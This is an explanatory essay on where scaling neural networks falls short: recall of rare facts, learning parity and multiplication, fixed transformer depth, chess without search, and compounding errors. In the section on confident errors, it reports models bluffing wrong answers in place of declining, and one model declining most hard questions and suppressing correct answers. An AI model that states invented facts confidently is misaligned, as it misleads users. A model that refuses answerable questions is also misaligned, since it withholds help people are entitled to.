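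### Whether small models are catching up on facts

A newer small model often matches an older large one on reasoning tests. According to one estimate, known as the densing law, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves every three and a half months. Li calculates that if this were true of facts, scores on his benchmark would rise by 1.29 points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.33. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at fixed size.

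Small models have caught up on reasoning tests but not on rare facts, as we would expect if storage were limited. Li's data rule out fast progress more firmly than slow progress. At the upper end of the margin, the parameters needed for a given score would still halve about every 14 months.

Two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, re-ran the first version and found serious faults. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, and found that the code scored models differently from the paper's description. Correcting both problems cut Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. In his reply to *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li wrote that his AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that he had known it was premature. His revised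 estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which is too wide to be much use. However, in every check that Benjamin and Lawrence made, scores still rose with model size and showed no clear rise over time.

Written reasoning helps only a little with facts, adding 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, at 17.3 points. The gain was largest on the middle tiers and disappeared on tier 7, which suggests that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones.

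Li's results also agree with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models learn a fact more easily when more documents mention it. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of the names right but only 47% of the founding years. For the most obscure entities, they got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right. Documents often repeat the name of a famous bridge but seldom mention the year it opened, so the date has a much lower utility in Huang and colleagues' sense.

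### From a missing fact to a confident error

If a model has learned only that a museum opened in the nineteenth century, a sensible prediction gives each of the hundred years a probability of 1%. The surprise is then 6.6 bits, about the lowest possible with so little information. But when the model writes its answer, it has to choose one year. That year is probably wrong, yet the sentence looks exactly like one about a museum whose opening year the model has learned, so readers can't see the model's uncertainty. In Li's tests, 37% to 47% of responses to questions about years were wrong, compared with under 1% of those about capitals.

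Kalai and colleagues (2025) gave two explanations for why models do this so often. One concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Statisticians commonly use the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, then roughly a fifth of the birthdays people might ask about don't appear at all, and a model trained only to predict text should get at least about that share wrong. More text repeats some of these birthdays, but it also adds new people who are mentioned only once.

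Their other explanation is grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty it should always guess. With a penalty of one point it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with three points, more than 75%. Li's first version deducted a point for each wrong answer. The revised version deducts nothing, which makes the scoring simpler but also rewards guessing.

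How often a model guesses varies greatly between developers, and even between models from the same developer. Li tested models without access to search and, among the questions in tiers 5 to 7 that each model failed to answer correctly, counted how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

| Models | Share of failures that were wrong answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
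| Google's smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| Claude models | 11% on average, from 3% to 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | 3–4% |

Size can't explain these differences, because GPT-5 mini and nano are the small models in their family and they hardly ever bluff. The questions about computer scientists include an instruction to admit not knowing the person, so bluffing rates may be higher in ordinary use.

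A model that declines more questions can also give fewer correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of the benchmark correctly, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, answered only 51.1% correctly and declined 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model. If the newer model knows as much as the older one, which Li thinks plausible but can't confirm, its training suppressed many right answers along with the wrong ones. Developers can already make a model decline when it doesn't know the answer, but it is harder to make it decline only then.

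### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several papers argue that no amount of scaling can end hallucination, the usual name for these confident errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main proofs.

One proof uses diagonalisation. It lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. The proof is valid, but its true answers are chosen to contradict the models. It shows that no single model would be right under every possible set of true answers, which has no bearing on whether a model can be right about the capital of Portugal. It also counts any answer that differs from the truth as a hallucination,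 so even a model that always replied "I don't know" would hallucinate.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model fails on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof contains a slip. It chooses which model to contradict at question k by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. The proof works if the construction returns to every model infinitely often, though the truth it uses is still invented.

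The halting problem is a more serious case because its questions have real answers. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A language model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes on this problem. If it made only finitely many, the model and a table of corrections would together form the program that Turing proved impossible. Mohsin and colleagues argue that such questions come up in practice, as when a programmer asks whether a loop will end. But the theorem is about all programs, and people can settle the question for most of the loops they write. The theorem also assumes that the model always answers yes or no, so it doesn't apply to a model that may decline to answer.

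The proofs about finite capacity come closest to ordinary questions. A model of limited size can't reproduce a body of facts that takes more bits to describe than the model can hold, which is the storage limit again. Facts with no pattern also require examples of each one. Mohsin and colleagues put the number of examples needed for m yes-or-no facts at a multiple of

$$\frac{m}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}$$

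where ε is the allowed error rate and δ the allowed chance of failure. This seems too pessimistic if the examples are accurate. With m ln(m/δ) examples drawn evenly, a learner sees every fact at least once with probability of at least 1 − δ, and can then simply remember them. For a million facts and a 99% chance of success, that is about 18 million examples. Real text is nowhere near even, which is why rare facts are such a problem in practice.

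These capacity results show that a model of any given size will lack some facts, but not that it must state falsehoods about them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Such a program would be much less useful than a chatbot, but it shows that missing facts need not lead to confident errors.

### Looking the fact up

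Chiang ended his article by asking what use a blurry copy is to someone who still has the original. One use is to help find and read the original. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, so the model doesn't have to store each fact.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this on the GPT-Neo family, whose largest member has 20 billion parameters. When they supplied the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose dramatically, especially on rare facts. The models now did best on the rarest questions, as people had, which reversed the usual trend. Supplying three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search helped less, but accuracy was still higher than without any supplied text at every level of rarity.

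A small model with a good search program can answer questions about rare facts that a far larger model may fail to answer without one. This counts as a neural network succeeding alone only if "alone" is read very loosely, since the facts are stored outside the network. Scale may still matter, because the model has to recognise which passage answers the question and use it correctly.

Retrieval can also fail. Kandpal and colleagues found that the search program was somewhat worse at finding passages about rare facts. Mohsin and colleagues add that a prompt has limited room and that irrelevant passages may rank above the right one. Sometimes the source is wrong. When Li checked obscure Wikidata entries against the web, about 95% of the founding years were right, but only 25% of the headquarters locations were, and many of the locations were out of date.

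## Exact rules that training has trouble finding

A search program can look up the year a museum opened, but no document lists the products of all pairs of four-digit numbers, so a network that multiplies unaided has to contain the rule. Some setting of its parameters must compute the rule, and gradient descent must be able to reach such a setting from a random start. The training data must also contain enough examples, and gradient descent may need far more of them than are needed to determine the rule.

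A larger network can express more rules, but gradient descent won't necessarily find them. Even when learning a rule would greatly reduce the loss, the gradient may give almost no indication of how to change the weights to learn it. The scaling reply, that lowering the loss eventually favours a rule over memorised cases, doesn't address this problem.

### No credit for a near miss

The standard example is parity, which *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes with a light bulb and a row of switches. Suppose there are 50 switches, and the bulb is on when an odd number of a particular five are on, while the other 45 do nothing. A learner sees the state of the bulb for random settings of all 50 switches and has to work out which five matter.

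There are 2,118,760 possible sets of five. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 30 examples almost always leave only the right one. A network with only five hidden units can express the rule.

Parity is hard to learn because a nearly right guess does no better than a bad one. Suppose switches 1 to 5 matter and the learner guesses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The guess predicts the bulb correctly only when switches 5 and 6 are in the same position, which is half the time. Every other wrong set also predicts the bulb correctly exactly half the time. Parity lacks the correlations between small parts of the input and the label that made the random hierarchy model learnable.

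Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed what this does to the gradient. Let h be the true rule, with values of +1 and −1, and let g be the rate at which the network's output changes with one parameter. With squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on h is the average of h times g. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of these averages, added up over all candidate rules, can't exceed the average of g². If there are M candidates, then on average

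$$\left(\mathbb{E}[h\,g]\right)^2 \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{M}$$

With 2,118,760 candidates, the informative part of the gradient is typically at most 1/1,456 of the size of g, whatever the network's architecture. In the paper's experiment, any subset of the inputs could matter, and the network had ten times as many hidden units as inputs, more than enough to express every parity. With around 30 inputs, and so about a billion candidates, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

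Training can fail like this without getting stuck in a false minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses a type of network for which parity has essentially no false minima. It proves that even when the network has half-learned the rule, every path to lower loss can start out extremely flat.

### What the lower bounds prove

The general theory behind these results concerns statistical-query learners, which can query only averages over the data, not individual examples. Each answer contains a small error. Gradient descent is similar, because each update is an average over a batch. Unless the averages are very precise, a statistical-query learner that has to find k relevant switches among n needs a number of queries that grows roughly as n<sup>k</sup>, which is not much better than trying the sets of k switches one by one.

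Other ways of learning avoid this limit. Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, treats each example as an equation about which switches matter. It can find the five switches from a little over 50 examples in almost no time. But it fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe no fast method exists in that case.

The bounds also leave some room for ordinary training to succeed. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a nearly uninformative average gradient doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail, since the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from gradients on individual inputs. The formal proofs add errors to the gradient. One of the main results holds only for certain adversarial errors, as Kim and Suzuki (2024) note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently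 with Chain of Thought*, and real rounding errors are not adversarial.

### Progress that the loss hides

Networks do learn small parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including transformers, to find two to four relevant bits among 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly in line with the lower bound. The loss stayed at the level of guessing for most of training and then dropped suddenly.

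The weights on the relevant inputs grew steadily while the loss was flat, and the drop that followed wasn't the result of a lucky random search. Such a search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did.

Such progress is possible because an untrained network responds a little to every switch, not just to one particular set. If four of 51 switches matter and a unit fires when more than half of the 51 are on, the average gradient is nearly 16 times as large for a relevant switch as for an irrelevant one, according to a formula in Barak and colleagues' proof. But even for a relevant switch, that gradient is only about 0.001, while the value for a single example typically varies by about 0.7. The difference therefore takes hundreds of thousands of examples to show up clearly, although about 18 examples contain enough information to identify the four relevant switches.

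These experiments qualify the sceptical argument without refuting it. A network may still be learning while its loss is flat. However, the hardest combination in the main tests, four bits out of 30, has only 27,405 candidate sets, and on larger problems the number of steps grew faster than the initial trend.

### What width adds

Edelman and colleagues combine the resources that training uses into one condition. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of updates and τ the error in the gradient, which takes about 1/τ² examples to achieve. For some parity, training learns nothing, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

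$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\,\delta} \le \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

One resource can make up for a shortage of another. When data are scarce, a wide network works as a parallel search. Its units start with different random weights, and some may happen to be well placed to pick out the relevant switches. A wider network is more likely to contain such a unit, so it can learn from fewer examples.

This benefit has limits. When Barak and colleagues supplied unlimited fresh examples, increasing the width beyond a certain point did not make networks learn faster. In the lazy regime, where a network's features barely change, networks of any width still need about n<sup>k</sup> examples.

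The problem can also be made too large for any training budget. For five switches out of 50, the right-hand side is about a million, which a network with 1,000 parameters exceeds after 1,000 updates. The bound then no longer rules out success, though it doesn't guarantee it. For an unknown 100 switches out of 200, there are about 9 × 10<sup>58</sup> candidate sets, while a trillion parameters, a million updates and ten trillion examples multiply to only 10<sup>31</sup>. Gaussian elimination would need a little over 200 examples to find the right set.

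### Smooth functions first

Parity is an extreme case of a rapidly varying function, since flipping any relevant switch reverses the answer. Networks have a milder form of the same difficulty with ordinary curves. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which networks trained to fit a sum of sine waves learned the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fast waves were larger and so accounted for more of the error. This tendency is called spectral bias.

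For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that training time grows as the square of the function's frequency, so detail ten times finer would take a hundred times as long to learn. This delay is serious but far milder than the delay for parity.

The bias doesn't go away when networks get larger. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that a form of it holds for networks with far more units than they need. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) also reports it in modern image classifiers. Changes that improved these classifiers' accuracy tended to produce functions that varied faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class, so finer variation isn't always better.

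Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a problem where changing the method helped but using a bigger network did not. The network received 100 points along a line with a few sharp bends and had to recover where the line bent and by how much. A single layer connecting every input to every output converged very slowly and was inaccurate at the bends. A deeper network, with hundreds of units per layer, also missed the fine detail there. The exact solution applies the weights 1, −2 and 1 to each group of three neighbouring points, which gives zero wherever the line is straight. When the researchers restricted the network to one small filter of this kind and rescaled its inputs, it quickly became extremely accurate.

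A network may also learn an easier pattern instead of the exact rule. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with simpler networks on noisy parity tasks. It reports that a strong bias toward simple functions helps transformers handle noise, but often stops them from learning certain complex features when a shortcut is available.

### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication is a more realistic test, because the rule is useful and a partly right answer earns some credit. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The model had to write the answer directly, starting with the units digit. It got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete answers, and longer training made no difference.

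The model learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost at once, and the hundreds later. It never learned the four digits in between. To see why those are harder, number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and call them a<sub>i</sub> in one number and b<sub>j</sub> in the other. The running total for column k is

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

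where the last term is the carry from the column before. The answer's digit in that column is the last digit of t<sub>k</sub>.

In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the units digit depends only on 1 × 5. The thousands digit comes from four products, which add up to 48, plus a carry of 1 from the hundreds. The total is 49, so the digit is 9. That carry depends on six other products, so ten of the sixteen products can affect this one digit. The leading digit is easier because a rough estimate usually gives it. The model had therefore learned the approximate size of the answer and its last few digits, but not the exact digits in the middle, much as sceptics would predict.

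To find the missing dependency, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. The middle output digits did not change as they should when the lower-order input digits that contribute to their carries changed. The running total was also much harder to read from this model's internal activations than from those of a model that had learned to multiply.

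The successful model had the same two layers, so the network was large enough. It was trained differently, with examples that at first included the written working. The team removed a few tokens of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remained. This model got every test problem right. It had learned to store products of digit pairs at earlier positions and retrieve them when needed.

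The team then tried a much smaller change. They kept the original examples but added a second term to the loss that penalised the model when a simple readout from two of its attention heads got the running total wrong. Accuracy rose to 99% without the model writing out any working.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found that even this hint may be unnecessary. They trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters on a million problems, chosen to include many carries. It got 1% right when the digits were run together and 89% when there was a space between them. A plausible reason is that, without spaces, the activations at each digit have to both represent that digit and predict the next one, while a space provides a separate position for computing the next digit and its carry.

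| Training | Layers | Complete answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, answers only | 2 | under 1% |
| Bai and colleagues, answers only | 12 | about 1% |
| Bai and colleagues, working gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Bai and colleagues, running total added to the loss | 2 | 99% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, digits run together | 6 | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, digits separated by spaces | 6 | 78–89% in three runs |

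Satariyan and colleagues trained the version without spaces only once, and they haven't ruled out that the extra positions help just by allowing more computation. Still, the result suggests that a network may fail to learn an exact rule because of a detail as minor as how the data is laid out.

Bai and colleagues overstate their case when they write that scaling does not help. They tested one larger network, and they cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% accuracy before levelling off. The experiments are not directly comparable, but the earlier result suggests that larger models can do better. Wei (2026) reports in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that another team raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% with a combination of techniques, including reversing the order of the answer's digits,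 adding layers and starting with shorter numbers.

Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the problem as a line of digits. His system lays out the products of binary digits on a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the step from numbers of up to six bits and then multiplied every tested pair correctly, including 50 pairs of 4,096-bit numbers. This shows how small the rule is. However, the grid already contains every partial product, and the training data showed the correct result of each step, so the network didn't have to discover the method.

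### Supervising the steps

Parity also becomes easy when the training data include intermediate results. Suppose the learner of the five-switch rule sees the parity of the first two relevant switches, then of those two and a third, and so on. It first has to find the right pair among 1,225. Each later step combines the previous result with one more switch, so the learner again has to find one pair, from a slightly longer list. Even if it tried every pair at each of the four steps, it would check about 5,200 candidates instead of 2.1 million. More importantly, it would find out after each step whether it was right.

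Kim and Suzuki proved a result of this kind for a one-layer transformer. Their model combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one bit is left. When the loss covered every intermediate result and training supplied the correct earlier ones, the model could learn any parity in a single gradient update. When it had to rely on its own intermediate results, it still learned quickly with extra data for checking them. Kim and Suzuki simplified the transformer considerably and built in a function suited to combining two bits.

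*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn parity from written steps and then compute it without them, much as Bai and colleagues' successful model did for multiplication. In the experiments of *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers also learned parities when the worked steps came from several sources. This matters for language models because the solutions in their training text come from many authors.

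The steps a model writes out have to be small enough for it to learn. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes small models that wrote out their working but got no multi-digit multiplication problem right. For 983 × 43, one model correctly listed 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, then gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The training format put the whole addition in one step, so the hard part of the problem remained.

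### Whether real problems resemble parity

Supervised steps don't solve the original parity problem, because whoever writes them must already know which switches matter. This is no obstacle for multiplication, and much of the mathematics, programming and science in a language model's training text comes with some of its working. A written solution to the fence exercise, for example, defines the depth, then the length, then the area. Because the text splits the problem into these steps, the same next-token objective gives the model a separate correction at each one, and a wrong coefficient produces an error signal where it occurs.

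Some problems also split into parts without written steps. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that transformers learning to multiply five-digit numbers by a single digit learned the digits of the answer semi-independently, so each digit provided its own signal. Ordinary training on four-digit products shows that such signals may still not be enough.

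A problem made of easy parts can give a network almost no signal to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several pictures, each of a line sloping up or down, and asked whether the number of upward slopes was even or odd. Networks trained only on the final answer succeeded with one or two pictures and failed completely with three. They learned quickly when the training data also labelled the slope in each picture. Each picture was easy to classify, but the final answer gave almost no indication of which one the network had got wrong.

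Other real tasks may partly resemble parity. In tables of data, the right prediction often changes abruptly with the values in a few columns, and neural networks tend to do worse than decision trees. Edelman and colleagues took the methods that had helped with parity and tried them on 16 such tasks. Wider networks whose units each started with only a few input connections did better, and sometimes beat well-tuned decision-tree methods. This suggests that the tasks share some of parity's difficulty, but the same changes could help for other reasons.

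Physics and cryptography have closer matches. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) analyses strings of bits, each +1 or −1, that look random except that their product is always +1. If any one bit is removed, the rest are indistinguishable from coin tosses. The paper argues that neural networks can't learn this pattern efficiently, assuming that disguised versions of it are equally hard to learn from a random start. Some cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty of finding a similar rule, called a parity, from noisy examples, so a larger network is unlikely to break them just by training on their inputs and outputs.

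Barak and colleagues leave open how often language and programming contain parity-like searches. When people have solved a problem and written down the steps, a network has a good chance of learning the rule from them. Scale alone is much less likely to succeed when the data contain only final outcomes and several unknown factors matter only in combination. In such cases, people can't add the steps to the data until they have found the rule themselves.

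## Problems that need many exact steps

Even after a network has learned a rule, a hard problem may require it to apply that rule hundreds of times in a row. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, then swaps pairs of cups a thousand times and announces each swap. Tracking the ball through one swap is easy, but each new position depends on the previous one, so a single mistake will probably make the final answer wrong.

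A transformer that must immediately name the cup hiding the ball can't follow the ball swap by swap. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using only what earlier layers computed, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another, however long the input is. Widening the network adds computation within each layer but doesn't raise this limit. Adding layers does, but developers fix their number before training, and the list of swaps can always be longer.

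### What a fixed number of layers rules out

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this limit precise by comparing transformers with threshold circuits. These circuits are built from gates that each count their active inputs and compare the count with a fixed number. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The paper proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than anyone could use in practice.

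Multiplication and parity are both in TC<sup>0</sup>, so some fixed number of layers is enough to compute them. A limit on what fixed-depth networks can compute therefore doesn't explain why the networks failed to learn these rules.

Following the ball is probably outside TC<sup>0</sup>. The game is an example of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. These transformers cannot give an immediate answer for long enough inputs unless TC<sup>0</sup> equals a class called NC<sup>1</sup>, which most complexity theorists doubt but nobody has ruled out. Other limits depend on similar conjectures. For example, these transformers cannot work out everything that follows from a long list of rules such as "if A and B, then C" unless TC<sup>0</sup> contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time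 that grows no faster than some power of the input length. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of a concept depends on a deep tree of prerequisites, but leaves open whether general threshold circuits can solve the problem.

The limit also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and these may be very long. A solver could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That reduces a thousand swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds, and a million swaps in twenty. If a few layers were enough for each round, a network with a hundred layers could handle either list. If such a network loses track of the ball after fifty swaps, it has failed to learn this method, and the theorem doesn't explain why. Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*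 (2026) that the theory allows inputs of any length, whereas real models have a maximum.

Developers can train transformers at enormous scale because so much of the work happens in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will probably have a similar limit. If so, the parallelism that makes very large networks practical to train also keeps each forward pass shallow.

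### Writing the steps down

The cup game becomes easy if the model is allowed to write the ball's position after each swap. Every new token takes another forward pass, which only has to find the last written position and the next swap, then apply the swap. The text acts as a memory, and the number of sequential steps grows with its length.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute for an input of n tokens.

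| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to log n | Perhaps slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Any finite automaton, including the cup game |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

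*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly concludes that a transformer of fixed depth can compute whatever a circuit of T gates can if it writes out T steps. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also use an idealised form of attention and slightly change how the layers rescale their inputs. Writing out the steps can also take a lot of computation. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps would mean writing 100 million tokens.

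A looped transformer can do the extra steps without writing them as text, by passing its internal activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. According to work cited in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such a network can match any deterministic computation that a chain of thought performs in the same number of iterations. The limit goes away because the model does more sequential computation, which more training data or a wider network would not provide.

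### How much chess fits in one pass

A chessboard has only 64 squares, so a theorem about ever longer inputs doesn't apply to it. But choosing a good move seems to require working through many continuations, which makes chess a practical test of how much of that work a network can do in a single pass.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to judge chess moves without examining the moves that could follow. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest network has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It evaluates each legal move in a separate pass and plays the one with the highest estimate.

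The team compared its networks with programs that search through possible continuations, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines this search with neural networks. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs. On this scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
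| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the networks' scores. Making the network fifteen times larger added 234 points, and then doubling its size added another 40. Search added 440 points to Leela and cut its failure rate on puzzles from 4.1% to 0.4%. A single pass through a network can therefore approximate search well, but in these tests search removed errors that mostly remained when the network was made larger.

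In smaller experiments with a fixed number of parameters, accuracy on puzzles rose from 54.7% with 2 layers to 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32. More layers could in principle carry out a longer calculation, but either a longer calculation would not have helped the deepest network or the network did not learn one.

The 270-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and people often resign lost positions that programs would play on. But strong players who reviewed the games found that in most of the network's losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, the network took a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn move. It evaluated the position well overall but got one exact sequence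 wrong, as sceptics would predict.

Some of its other mistakes were unrelated to depth. The network's only input was the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It also scored a forced win in three moves the same as one in five, because the training data gave both a 100% chance of winning, so it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. The team fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the moves in overwhelmingly won positions, so the rating against people reflects a little help from Stockfish.

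Later work has improved play without search only slightly. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained Leela's strongest transformer further on games against itself. It then solved 94.9% of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81% of forced mates in four, up from 77%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved more on them but lost about 260 rating points.

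In 71% of the original network's failures, the right move was its second choice. Earlier studies of a smaller Leela network found that the middle layers often identified a winning move and the final layers then replaced it with a safer one. Some apparent failures to look ahead may therefore be failures to choose the right move after finding it. The extra training recovered such near misses, but it recovered none of the moves to which the original network gave a probability below about 5%.

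Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling these networks grandmasters, although *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the term for the network they started from. The evidence of how the networks perform against people comes from fast online games and a five-game match against one player rated above 2100. Nobody has tested them in slow games, where people have time to find an exact refutation.

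Recognising a pattern can sometimes replace a long calculation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a Leela transformer recognising a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely. The model found the only move that draws and evaluated the position correctly. A search that stops after a certain number of moves can show only that neither side has made progress so far.

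Language models are much weaker at chess than these specialised networks, even when they write out their reasoning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports no known case, as of April 2026, of a language model reaching competition level this way. A chain of thought makes a long calculation possible, but the model still has to choose useful lines and keep track of the board without mistakes.

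### How errors add up

If each step is correct with probability p, and mistakes are independent and fatal, the probability of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps that a model completes half the time is then

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
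| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. It is a serious objection to the claim that slow gains on short questions mean scaling has stopped being useful. Long tasks also demand high reliability, since a 90% chance of completing 10,000 steps requires a per-step error rate of about one in 100,000.

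LeCun has used the same arithmetic to argue against language models in general. In talks, he assumes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that no mistake can be corrected. A proof of a thousand tokens may contain only thirty where the model could plausibly go wrong. The model can also check its work and correct mistakes.

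A model that sometimes makes errors can still complete long tasks if its steps are checked. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of steps, and a check finds and corrects 90% of these errors. About 0.1% of steps then remain wrong, which raises the chance of getting all 100 steps of a task right from 37% to about 90%. If further checks are independent, each one cuts the remaining errors by another factor of ten, so a task ten times longer needs only one more check per step for the same chance of success.

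Real checks are rarely independent, though. A model that has misread a condition may misread it again when it checks, and may build on its mistake as if it were a given fact. LeCun's formula reasonably describes a model that can't detect its errors. How well a model detects them has to be tested, and may vary a good deal between tasks.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) became one of the most widely discussed sceptical papers on language models. The researchers, at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles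 involved jumping checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

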